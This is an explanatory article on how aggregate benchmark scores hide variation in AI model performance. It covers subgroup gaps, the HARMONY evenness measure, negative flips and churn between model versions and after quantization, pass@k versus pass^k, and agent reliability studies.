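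How large a gap between groups looks depends on how the evaluator reports it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The difference is 9 percentage points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected. If the report gave accuracies of 99% and 90% instead, many readers would think the system served the two groups similarly well. A single accuracy figure can also combine errors that harm different people. When face recognition controls entry to a workplace, a false match harms the employer by letting in an intruder, while a missed match locks out an employee.

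### How often language-model benchmarks give subscores

For language models, the groups are usually kinds of question. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that about 80% gave scores for subsets of the test, such as levels of difficulty, and about 72% included information about the items, such as topic or language. The papers that introduce benchmarks therefore seldom report only a total score, but much of the detail is lost later, when developers and leaderboards quote only the total.

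However, most of these subscores are hard to interpret. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at least 64% must have published subscores without either.

### HARMONY, a measure of evenness

Long tables of subscores are hard to compare across many benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose HARMONY, a single number from 0 to 1 that measures how well a benchmark's average represents a model's results on the benchmark's parts. They calculate it in five steps.

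1. Divide the benchmark into k subdomains. Two questions count as similar if the model predicts similar words while working through their correct answers, and an algorithm groups similar questions together.
2. Measure the model's accuracy a_i on each subdomain, and calculate the mean μ = Σ w_i × a_i, where w_i is the subdomain's share of the questions.
3. Give each subdomain a closeness score, K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²). This is 1 if the accuracy equals the mean and falls towards 0 as it moves away. The bandwidth b, which sets how fast it falls, is 1.48 times the median distance of the accuracies from their own median, or 0.02 if that is larger.
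4. Multiply each closeness score by the subdomain's share of the questions, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call these p_i.
5. Calculate the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, and divide it by its maximum: H = −(Σ p_i × log p_i)/log k.

Here is an example with four subdomains of equal size, a mean of 70% and a bandwidth of 0.148:

| Accuracy | Closeness K | Share p |
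|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

HARMONY is 0.69 in this case. It would be 1 if all four accuracies were the same.

The formula can also give misleading results. A model that scores 90% on one half of a test and 50% on the other has a HARMONY of 1, the same as a model that scores 70% on both, because the two halves are equally large and equally far from the mean. But a model that scores 70% on two subdomains has a HARMONY of only 0.47 if one contains 90% of the questions and the other 10%, even though its average equals its score on each. The measure also largely ignores the size of the differences, because the bandwidth grows with them. If every accuracy in the table were half as far from the mean, HARMONY would still be 0.69. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended it to describe the pattern of results, not the size of the differences,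 and they recommend it as a supplement to subdomain scores.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2. HARMONY varied widely between benchmarks, and those with a low average also tended to vary more from model to model. Larger models had less even results in the Qwen and Llama families but more even results in the Gemma and OLMo families. During the pretraining of two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily, while overall accuracy changed only slightly.

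They then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It shifted more, often by a statistically significant amount, on benchmarks with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research. The pattern was the same when every benchmark lost an equal share of its questions, so it did not arise only because the benchmarks with low HARMONY had lost more of theirs, up to half. Scores on those benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the mix of questions. The rebalanced mix is not necessarily the right one, because real users may ask many similar questions.

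The subdomain scores give mixed evidence. On BoolQ, the largest of five Qwen3 models came first or tied for first in all ten subdomains, so the total ranked it correctly for every kind of question. On MMLU's college physics questions, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) beat the one with 4 billion by 69.6% to 58.8% overall. But the smaller model scored higher on special relativity, by 71.4% to 57.1%, and on electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7%. These reversals could easily be luck, because the smaller model got only two more of the 14 special relativity questions right and one more of the six electromagnetism questions.

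Real differences in a model's scores across topics may still be harmless. Some topics have harder questions than others, so equal scores on all of them would not mean equal ability. A law firm also has no reason to prefer a model that is as good at chemistry as at law.

### Groups that move in opposite directions

A change can help one kind of question and harm another. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict the next dialogue act in a conversation. A dialogue act is what an utterance does, such as asking a question or confirming a detail. The researchers deliberately leaked information by including the previous act from the test conversation, with its correct label, among the examples the models learned from. A model that copies this label will be right when the next act is the same (a continuation) and wrong when it is different (a transition).

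The effect on the average depends on how common each kind is. In AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, 23.2% of the acts are continuations. The leak made a simple word-based classifier assign about 25% more probability to the correct act on continuations and about 7% less on transitions. Transitions are more than three times as common, so the two effects almost cancel, leaving an average decline of about 0.4%.

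Amini and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on two samples of questions each from AMI and SGD (a collection of task-oriented dialogues). Each model received four labelled examples, drawn either from any conversation, including the test one, or only from other conversations. In all eight combinations of model, collection and sample, allowing examples from the test conversation raised the probability of the correct act on continuations and lowered it on transitions, although four of the 16 effects were within the margin of error. Overall accuracy changed by between −5 and +4 points.

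On AMI, the leak raised Qwen's overall accuracy by 3.6 points across the two samples. In the first sample, Qwen also wrongly repeated the previous act on 34% of transitions with the leak, compared with 10% without it. On SGD, the leak lowered Mistral's accuracy by 3.8 points. A leak can therefore make a model look better or worse, and comparing overall scores does not reliably detect it.

Amini and colleagues avoided the risk of choosing groups to suit a conclusion, because their two groups follow directly from how copying works and they fixed the criteria for their main tests before seeing the results. The size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models. With labelled examples, both language models scored at most 16.3% on AMI, below the 23.2% they would have scored by always repeating the previous act. A third type of model, a small language model trained specifically for the task,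 showed no detectable effect from the leaked label.

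## Gains and losses on single questions that cancel out

Researchers use the term "churn" for the total change on single questions between two versions of a model, counting both gains and losses instead of letting them cancel out. They first measured it with one answer per question from each version, but later studies asked every question many times to separate real changes from luck.

### Negative flips

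A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate, the share of all items that are negative flips, in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They worked on image classifiers, and their example is photo software whose upgrade makes new mistakes on a user's old pictures.

Negative flips can occur without an upgrade. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both had 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no change in accuracy. In another pair, each network was wrong on about 30% of the images. Independent errors would have produced a negative flip rate of 21%, but the actual rate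 was 6.4%, so the two networks mostly failed on the same images.

The rate can fall without any gain in accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one got right. The rate dropped from 6.4% to 2.4%, but the error rate rose by 0.2 points.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flips in language models, which are items that the older model gets right and the newer one gets wrong. They fine-tuned two generations of Meta's open models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short text. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the items were negative flips, so another 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right. Updates that brought large gains produced fewer negative flips. Between Microsoft's Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, accuracy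 on the same test rose from 32% to 70% and the negative flip rate was 2.5%, partly because Phi 1 had got few items right in the first place.

Echterhoff and colleagues then trained Llama 2 further, training its predictions towards the old model's wherever it got the next token wrong and towards the new model's elsewhere. This cut negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, perhaps because the resulting model combined what both models had learned.

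### Compressed models that keep their accuracy

Developers often compress a trained model by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits, a process called quantization. They usually check the result by comparing accuracy before and after. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) also counted flips, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Cutting Llama2-70b from 16 bits to 4 lowered its MMLU score by only 0.78 points, from 63.17%, but 5.65% of its answers flipped. About 3.2% of answers went from right to wrong, and about 2.4% went from wrong to right.

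The near balance between gains and losses is odd. Three of the options on a four-option question are wrong, so a random disturbance should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's confidence. The gap in probability between its two most probable options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. Compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. About half of those changed wrong answers must have become correct, more than the third expected from a random choice among the other three options.

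Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. To test open-ended conversation, they had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part prompts, and the 4-bit model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of ten. Two smaller Llama models showed no consistent decline, so this is at most weak evidence of a link between flips and worse conversation.

Some grades flip because of the system that runs the model. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave a small Qwen model the same 3,380 questions in a different order, with random word choice turned off, and about 1.7% of the grades changed. The order affects which requests the system processes together, and this affects how it rounds its calculations. Storing the model's working memory in 8 bits flipped 3.4% of the grades. In one comparison, 63 items became right and 61 became wrong. When Rane used software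 that removes the effect of processing requests together, reordering changed no grades, but the 8-bit memory still flipped 3.9%.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, made a similar comparison for two models that choose from fixed lists of options. Restarts and software changes altered up to 0.92% of their decisions, while 4-bit compression altered between 3.5% and 5.8%. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the bigger model gave six fewer right answers than the original, although 436 of its decisions got worse. Compression therefore does change decisions, but a count of changed decisions from one run of each version also includes some changes that compression did not cause.

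### Fifty attempts at every question

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured churn in three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They used 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Their method had five steps.

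1. They gave every item to each model 50 times, in separate conversations with the same settings. The share of correct answers is an estimate of the item's pass probability.
2. For each item, they compared the old and new counts with a Fisher exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the pass probability had not changed. They applied false-discovery control to the results.
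3. They classed an item as reliably better or worse if it passed this test and its share of correct answers had moved by at least 20 points.
4. They classed an item as practically unchanged if the 95% interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero. All remaining items were inconclusive.
5. They shuffled the version labels among the 100 responses to each item and repeated the whole classification, 1,000 times over.

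An item that falls from 50 correct answers out of 50 to 40 has a p-value of about 0.001 and counts as reliably worse. An item that falls from 30 to 20 also drops by 20 points, but its p-value is about 0.07, so it does not count. Near a pass probability of one half, an item has to move by almost 30 points to count.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically unchanged | Inconclusive |
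|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
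| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but it did reliably worse on 25 SuperGPQA questions, six Omni-MATH problems and 25 IFBench prompts. On Omni-MATH, 23 problems changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15 differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, so scores on some problems must have moved at least part of the way back to their GPT-5.4 level.

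Randomness in the answers can't explain these results. In all nine rows, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. False-discovery control still allows about 5% of the reported changes to be false on average, or roughly 23 of the 457 in the table. A change in OpenAI's service is harder to rule out. Xu and Wu queried the models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026, so a temporary fault while they were querying one model would look like a difference between versions.

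They also simulated an ordinary comparison with one answer per item by picking one of the 50 responses at random for each item and model. Of the 202 cases in the full data where an item got reliably worse, the single responses showed a negative flip in 87, no change in 105 and an apparent improvement in ten. Another 88 negative flips appeared on items that had not got reliably worse, so only about half of the negative flips marked a reliable loss.

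### Strict and loose scoring

Whether an update made a model worse can depend on how the evaluator scores the answers. IFBench uses only instructions that a program can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the IFBench paper, acknowledges that this leaves out many things real users ask for and makes some of the instructions seem contrived.

The program can score responses strictly or loosely, a distinction that comes from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a particular sentence, and the model puts part of that sentence in bold, the response fails because of the extra formatting characters. Loose scoring also checks slightly altered copies of the response, and passes the response if any copy meets the instruction. This keeps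 harmless formatting from causing a failure, but it can also pass responses that didn't follow the instruction. For example, a response that exceeds a length limit may pass once the program removes its first line.

Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict scoring (60.7% compared with 64.6%), but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from responses whose only fault, as far as the program could tell, was their format. A person reading the email would probably not notice the difference, but software that searches for the exact sentence would fail to find it.

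The item-level results in the table use strict scoring, so formatting probably accounts for some of the 13.3% of IFBench prompts on which Sol did reliably worse than GPT-5.5. The 0.04-point change in the loose scores is an average, so it could also hide gains and losses on individual prompts that cancel out.

### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli treated each benchmark item as a patient and gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each to four small open models. There were 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. The Reliable Change Index (RCI) of an item is

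RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

where p is the share of correct answers. The denominator comes from each model's standard error of measurement:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

Here SD is the spread of p across all items, and r is the reliability, or how well results from one half of the attempts agree with those from the other half. A change counts as reliable if the RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the standard errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so S_diff was 0.085 and the smallest reliable change was 0.167. With ten attempts, p moves in steps of 0.1, so an item has to gain or lose at least two correct answers for the change to be reliable.

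Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, although performance changed reliably on 21.3% of all questions (11.0% for the better and 10.3% for the worse). Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, and performance changed reliably on 28.0% of questions (15.3% for the better and 12.7% for the worse). More questions got worse than better in physics for the Llama family and in law for the Qwen family. Both families gained in the remaining three subjects.

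Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single run in which the models always chose the most likely next word. That run missed 179 of the 425 items that had changed reliably, or 42%. It flagged 329 items as changed, and 83 of these flags (25%) were false. Those 83 items are only about 5% of the unchanged items, although Cacioli reports that share as 25%. Some of the disagreement may also come from how words were chosen, which was partly random in the repeated runs.

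### How much of the churn is real

The RCI applies the same margin of error to every item, although chance affects some items much more than others. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their results will differ by at least two correct answers out of ten about half the time, and the RCI would count each such difference as reliable. Some of the churn Cacioli reports is therefore probably noise, especially the smaller changes.

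Cacioli also compared the counts with a shuffled baseline. In the Qwen family, 254 items got reliably worse. This is below the baseline's 95th percentile of 299, so Cacioli concludes that shuffling the version labels could produce this many losses. However, the shuffle seems to have swapped all ten results for an item together, which keeps the size of each change and randomizes only its direction. With 560 changed items, such a shuffle would produce about 280 losses on average and a 95th percentile of about 299, matching the reported figure. In that case, the comparison shows only that losses were not unusually common relative to gains, and doesn't test whether they were luck. The size of the changes suggests that most were real, because the median reliably changed Qwen item moved by nine answers out of ten.

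The Llama result is less secure because it depends on which count of changed items is used. The churn of 21.3% corresponds to 426 items, which split into 220 gains and 206 losses, both below the baseline of 229. But the comparison with the baseline uses 591 items, with 321 gains and 270 losses, both above it.

Regression toward the middle also inflates churn. Among the items that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten attempts, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. An item with zero or ten correct answers can only move toward the middle. Luck adds to the effect, because a model that does unusually well on an item in one set of attempts will tend to do less well on it in the next.

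Cacioli argues that regression can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect the same subjects in both families. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since if Llama 3 started out stronger in physics and Qwen 2.5 in law, each would have had more correct answers to lose in its stronger subject. Xu and Wu used 50 attempts per item and a stricter test, so their results are less affected by luck.

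The stricter test leaves 7.6% to 24.7% of items undecided, depending on the update and benchmark. If one version gets an item right 25 times out of 50 and the other 27 times, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −16 to +24 points, so the item is undecided. Some of these items have probably changed, but by too little for the test to detect, so the shares of reliably better and worse items leave out some real changes.

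The choice of benchmarks, however, probably raised churn. Xu and Wu tried 30 items from each of 11 candidates and kept only the benchmarks where at least 35% of the items had headroom, meaning that at least one model got the item right between 10% and 90% of the time. MMLU-Pro had only two such items. Churn would probably be much lower on a test like that, where the models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Cacioli's figures also depend heavily on which items are included. Churn in the Qwen family was 28% on the full set, but 86% after Cacioli removed the items that both versions always passed or always failed.

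### When churn matters

Churn matters a great deal for a product that relies on specific behaviour, but not for someone who draws tasks at random from the same mix as the benchmark, for whom the average is enough. Suppose a product uses ten fixed prompts, each with a 5% chance of becoming reliably worse in an update. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets worse is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if the model improves on average. Users are also more likely to notice losses than gains, because they tend to keep using a model for the tasks it already does well. Llama 2 got 14% of the HellaSwag items that Llama 1 had answered correctly wrong, so someone who used Llama 1 only for the items it got right would have seen accuracy fall from 100% to 86% after the update.

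Search engineers face this problem when they use a language model to grade how well a passage answers a query. They write a prompt, check the model's grades against human ones, and then rely on that prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept such prompts fixed and changed only the model. With one prompt, moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 raised exact agreement with the human grades from 46.8% to 54.1% on one collection and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another, but 5.7% of the grades went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues ran most models only once. They repeated some Gemini runs three times and the averages hardly moved, but individual grades could still have changed between runs.

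Sometimes the average score is enough to reveal a problem. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini under the same prompt, 28% of the grades went from right to wrong, and overall agreement fell by more than 20 points.

A company could try to avoid the losses by predicting which requests the new version will get wrong and sending them to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on small open models. The old model's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but much less well and less consistently on programming problems. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model also gives up some of the new model's gains. Only one of the three cases that Sheng and Lu highlight had a clear net benefit. It was 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about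 three of its 164 problems, and they chose the predictor after seeing the results. A company that depends on particular prompts would do better to run them many times on both versions before switching.

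## Being able to succeed and succeeding every time

Running the same prompt several times is informative even when the model has not changed, because two models with the same average score can differ in how their failures are spread across items and attempts.

Two measures tell such models apart. For an item with pass probability p, and attempts that are independent of one another,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

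pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. Evaluators average each measure over the items. With a single attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy. Suppose model A has a pass probability of 0.8 on every item, while model B always solves 80% of the items and never solves the rest:

| | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
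|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Models A and B differ as much in pass@k and pass^k as any two models with 80% accuracy can. If a model's average accuracy is m, its pass@k must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and its pass^k between m^k and m. Model A is at one end of each range, and model B is at the other.

To estimate these measures, an evaluator runs each item n times, where n is at least k, and looks at every group of k attempts. If a model gets five out of six attempts right, there are 15 groups of four, and five of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 33%, while pass@4 is 100%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

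### Customer service and τ-bench

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can run automatic tests on many attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work where this is impossible. The benchmark tests agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions, on customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The request and the database stay the same in every trial, and only the wording of the conversation varies.

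*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. (The paper labels the second figure pass@8, but pass@8 can't be lower than the rate for one attempt, so the figure must be pass^8.) With a 61% chance on every task, GPT-4o would have solved only about 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

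*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by single-attempt accuracy. Model A would get 0.64 and model B would get 1. However, a model with a 90% chance of passing each item would get 0.81, so higher accuracy alone can raise the ratio.

Pass^k is also an average over tasks, so it can hide changes that cancel out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore runs each task repeatedly under two conditions and tests for a change task by task, much as Xu and Wu did for model updates.

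### Sixteen right answers in a row

Models can be inconsistent on easy questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Every model answered each prompt six times, without web search or code.

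The strictest measure, family pass^4, counts a family as correct only if the model gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, or 16 answers in total. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, scored 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on families, and the lowest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

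Such a low score is less bad than it sounds, because even a model with a 90% chance of success on every prompt would sweep only 18.5% of the families (0.9^16 ≈ 0.185). A model with a 97.8% chance on every prompt would sweep 70%. Astra swept 92.4%, so its errors must have fallen mostly in a few families. Its error rate was about what it would have been if it had always failed the same 12 prompts and passed all the others.

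Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Faisal attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

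Results from a separate test of implicit cues in pictures and videos are consistent with this. According to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), the company Scale and the startup Elorian attributed 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to perception and only 5% to logic. More reasoning did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The best of 25 models scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people.

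The Google exam overstates how often models fail on everyday questions because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Four of the models came from Google or Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the questions may be slightly harder for newer Google and Anthropic models. The selection also makes progress harder to measure. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months, but some questions will have been kept because an older model happened to fail an attempt. A newer model would do better on those questions even if it were no more reliable.

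People are not perfectly consistent on these questions either. For each seed, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, but their average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%, below that of the best models. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each prompt right would answer every prompt correctly in only about 21% of the families. With 136 families, Astra's score has a 95% interval of roughly ±4.5 points.

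### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Success on every attempt is only one part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The team, which also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total:

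- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources on each run.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as by issuing a wrong refund, and how much harm this does.

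They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent ran every task five times, and again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated tool failures.

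Accuracy improved substantially over 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some were much more sensitive than others to rephrased requests.

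The measure of consistent outcomes counts consistent failure as well as consistent success. The score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², and these scores are averaged over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task that it always solves or always fails, and 0 on a task that it solves half the time. Model A would therefore score 0.36 and model B would score 1. If a better model solves half its attempts at a task that older models always failed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although most users would call this progress. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Their own explanation is that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

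The settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice where they could, but they could not do this for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models ran with the companies' default settings and were still generally more reliable than the others.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, connected the models to tools in only one way on each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. The evidence that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is therefore much stronger for these tasks than for agents in general.

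### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Pass@k is also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly "sharpens" a model, making it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. They found that the training raises single-attempt accuracy but does not improve pass@k once k is large enough.

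The ranking of two models can reverse depending on how many attempts they get. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises this to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. Accuracy on one attempt rises from 10% to 54%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 60%. The original model scores higher with nine or more attempts per problem.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier stage of training causes the sharpening. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues saved checkpoints while pretraining a small, 1-billion-parameter model, then applied reinforcement learning to these checkpoints with and without the imitation stage.

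On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, reinforcement learning after imitation raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, as the sharpening account predicts. Reinforcement learning without imitation raised both. At one very early checkpoint, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from early checkpoints did not improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues left these out of the main results. They suggest that imitation, rather than reinforcement learning, narrows the range of solutions a model tries. In those runs the model had imitated only one solution to each problem. When it imitated about 23 per problem, imitation alone gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning alone.

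These results show that reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@32, but they do not settle whether it creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a 48% chance of solving it within 32 attempts and a 99% chance within 256. Training that only made such rare successes more common would raise pass@32 without making any new problem solvable. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards, which fits the view that reinforcement learning builds on what the model can already do. They also found that reinforcement learning without imitation was less effective on harder competition problems until they added more mathematical text to pretraining.

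Testing with a very large k also fails to show whether the model can solve the problem, because lucky guesses start to count. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. An evaluator would have to check the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

### Matching the measure to the use

Pass@k is the right measure when software tests, a proof verifier or some other checker can easily check each attempt. The user then needs only one success, and k should be the number of attempts the budget allows. But the checker has to be accurate. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a hard problem, and the checker accepts every correct answer along with 2% of the wrong ones. If the user takes the first accepted answer, it will be wrong about 28% of the time.

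When there is no checker but the answers are short enough to compare, the user can take the most common of several answers. With five attempts per question, this would raise model A's score from 80% to at least 94%. It would not help model B, which repeats its mistakes. However, model B is easier to work with in one respect, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

Pass^k suits unattended work, where each attempt takes effect immediately. Here k should be the number of times the task will run before anyone checks the results. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time at a daily task has only a 55% chance of getting through 30 days without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed about 99.6% of the time. Errors can similarly compound over the many steps of a long task. Pass^k counts all failures equally, so a buyer also needs to know how much damage a failure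 would do.

If a person reviews every result before using it, ordinary accuracy is enough to estimate how many corrections they will need to make, and consistency matters less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is why programmers adopted AI coding assistants so widely while the tools were still unreliable. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable when it works alone.

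## The case that one number captures most of what matters

Defenders of aggregate scores argue that if a buyer tested models on every kind of question, with every group of users and over repeated attempts, most of that testing would be redundant, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.) The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

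### One component behind many benchmarks

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of the variation between models a single number can capture. The analyst usually rescales the benchmarks first, so that each has the same spread of scores. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most across the models, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component is their plain average, and its share of the total variance is

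(1 + (K − 1) × r)/K

For ten benchmarks, this is 10% if they are unrelated and 76% if r is 0.73.

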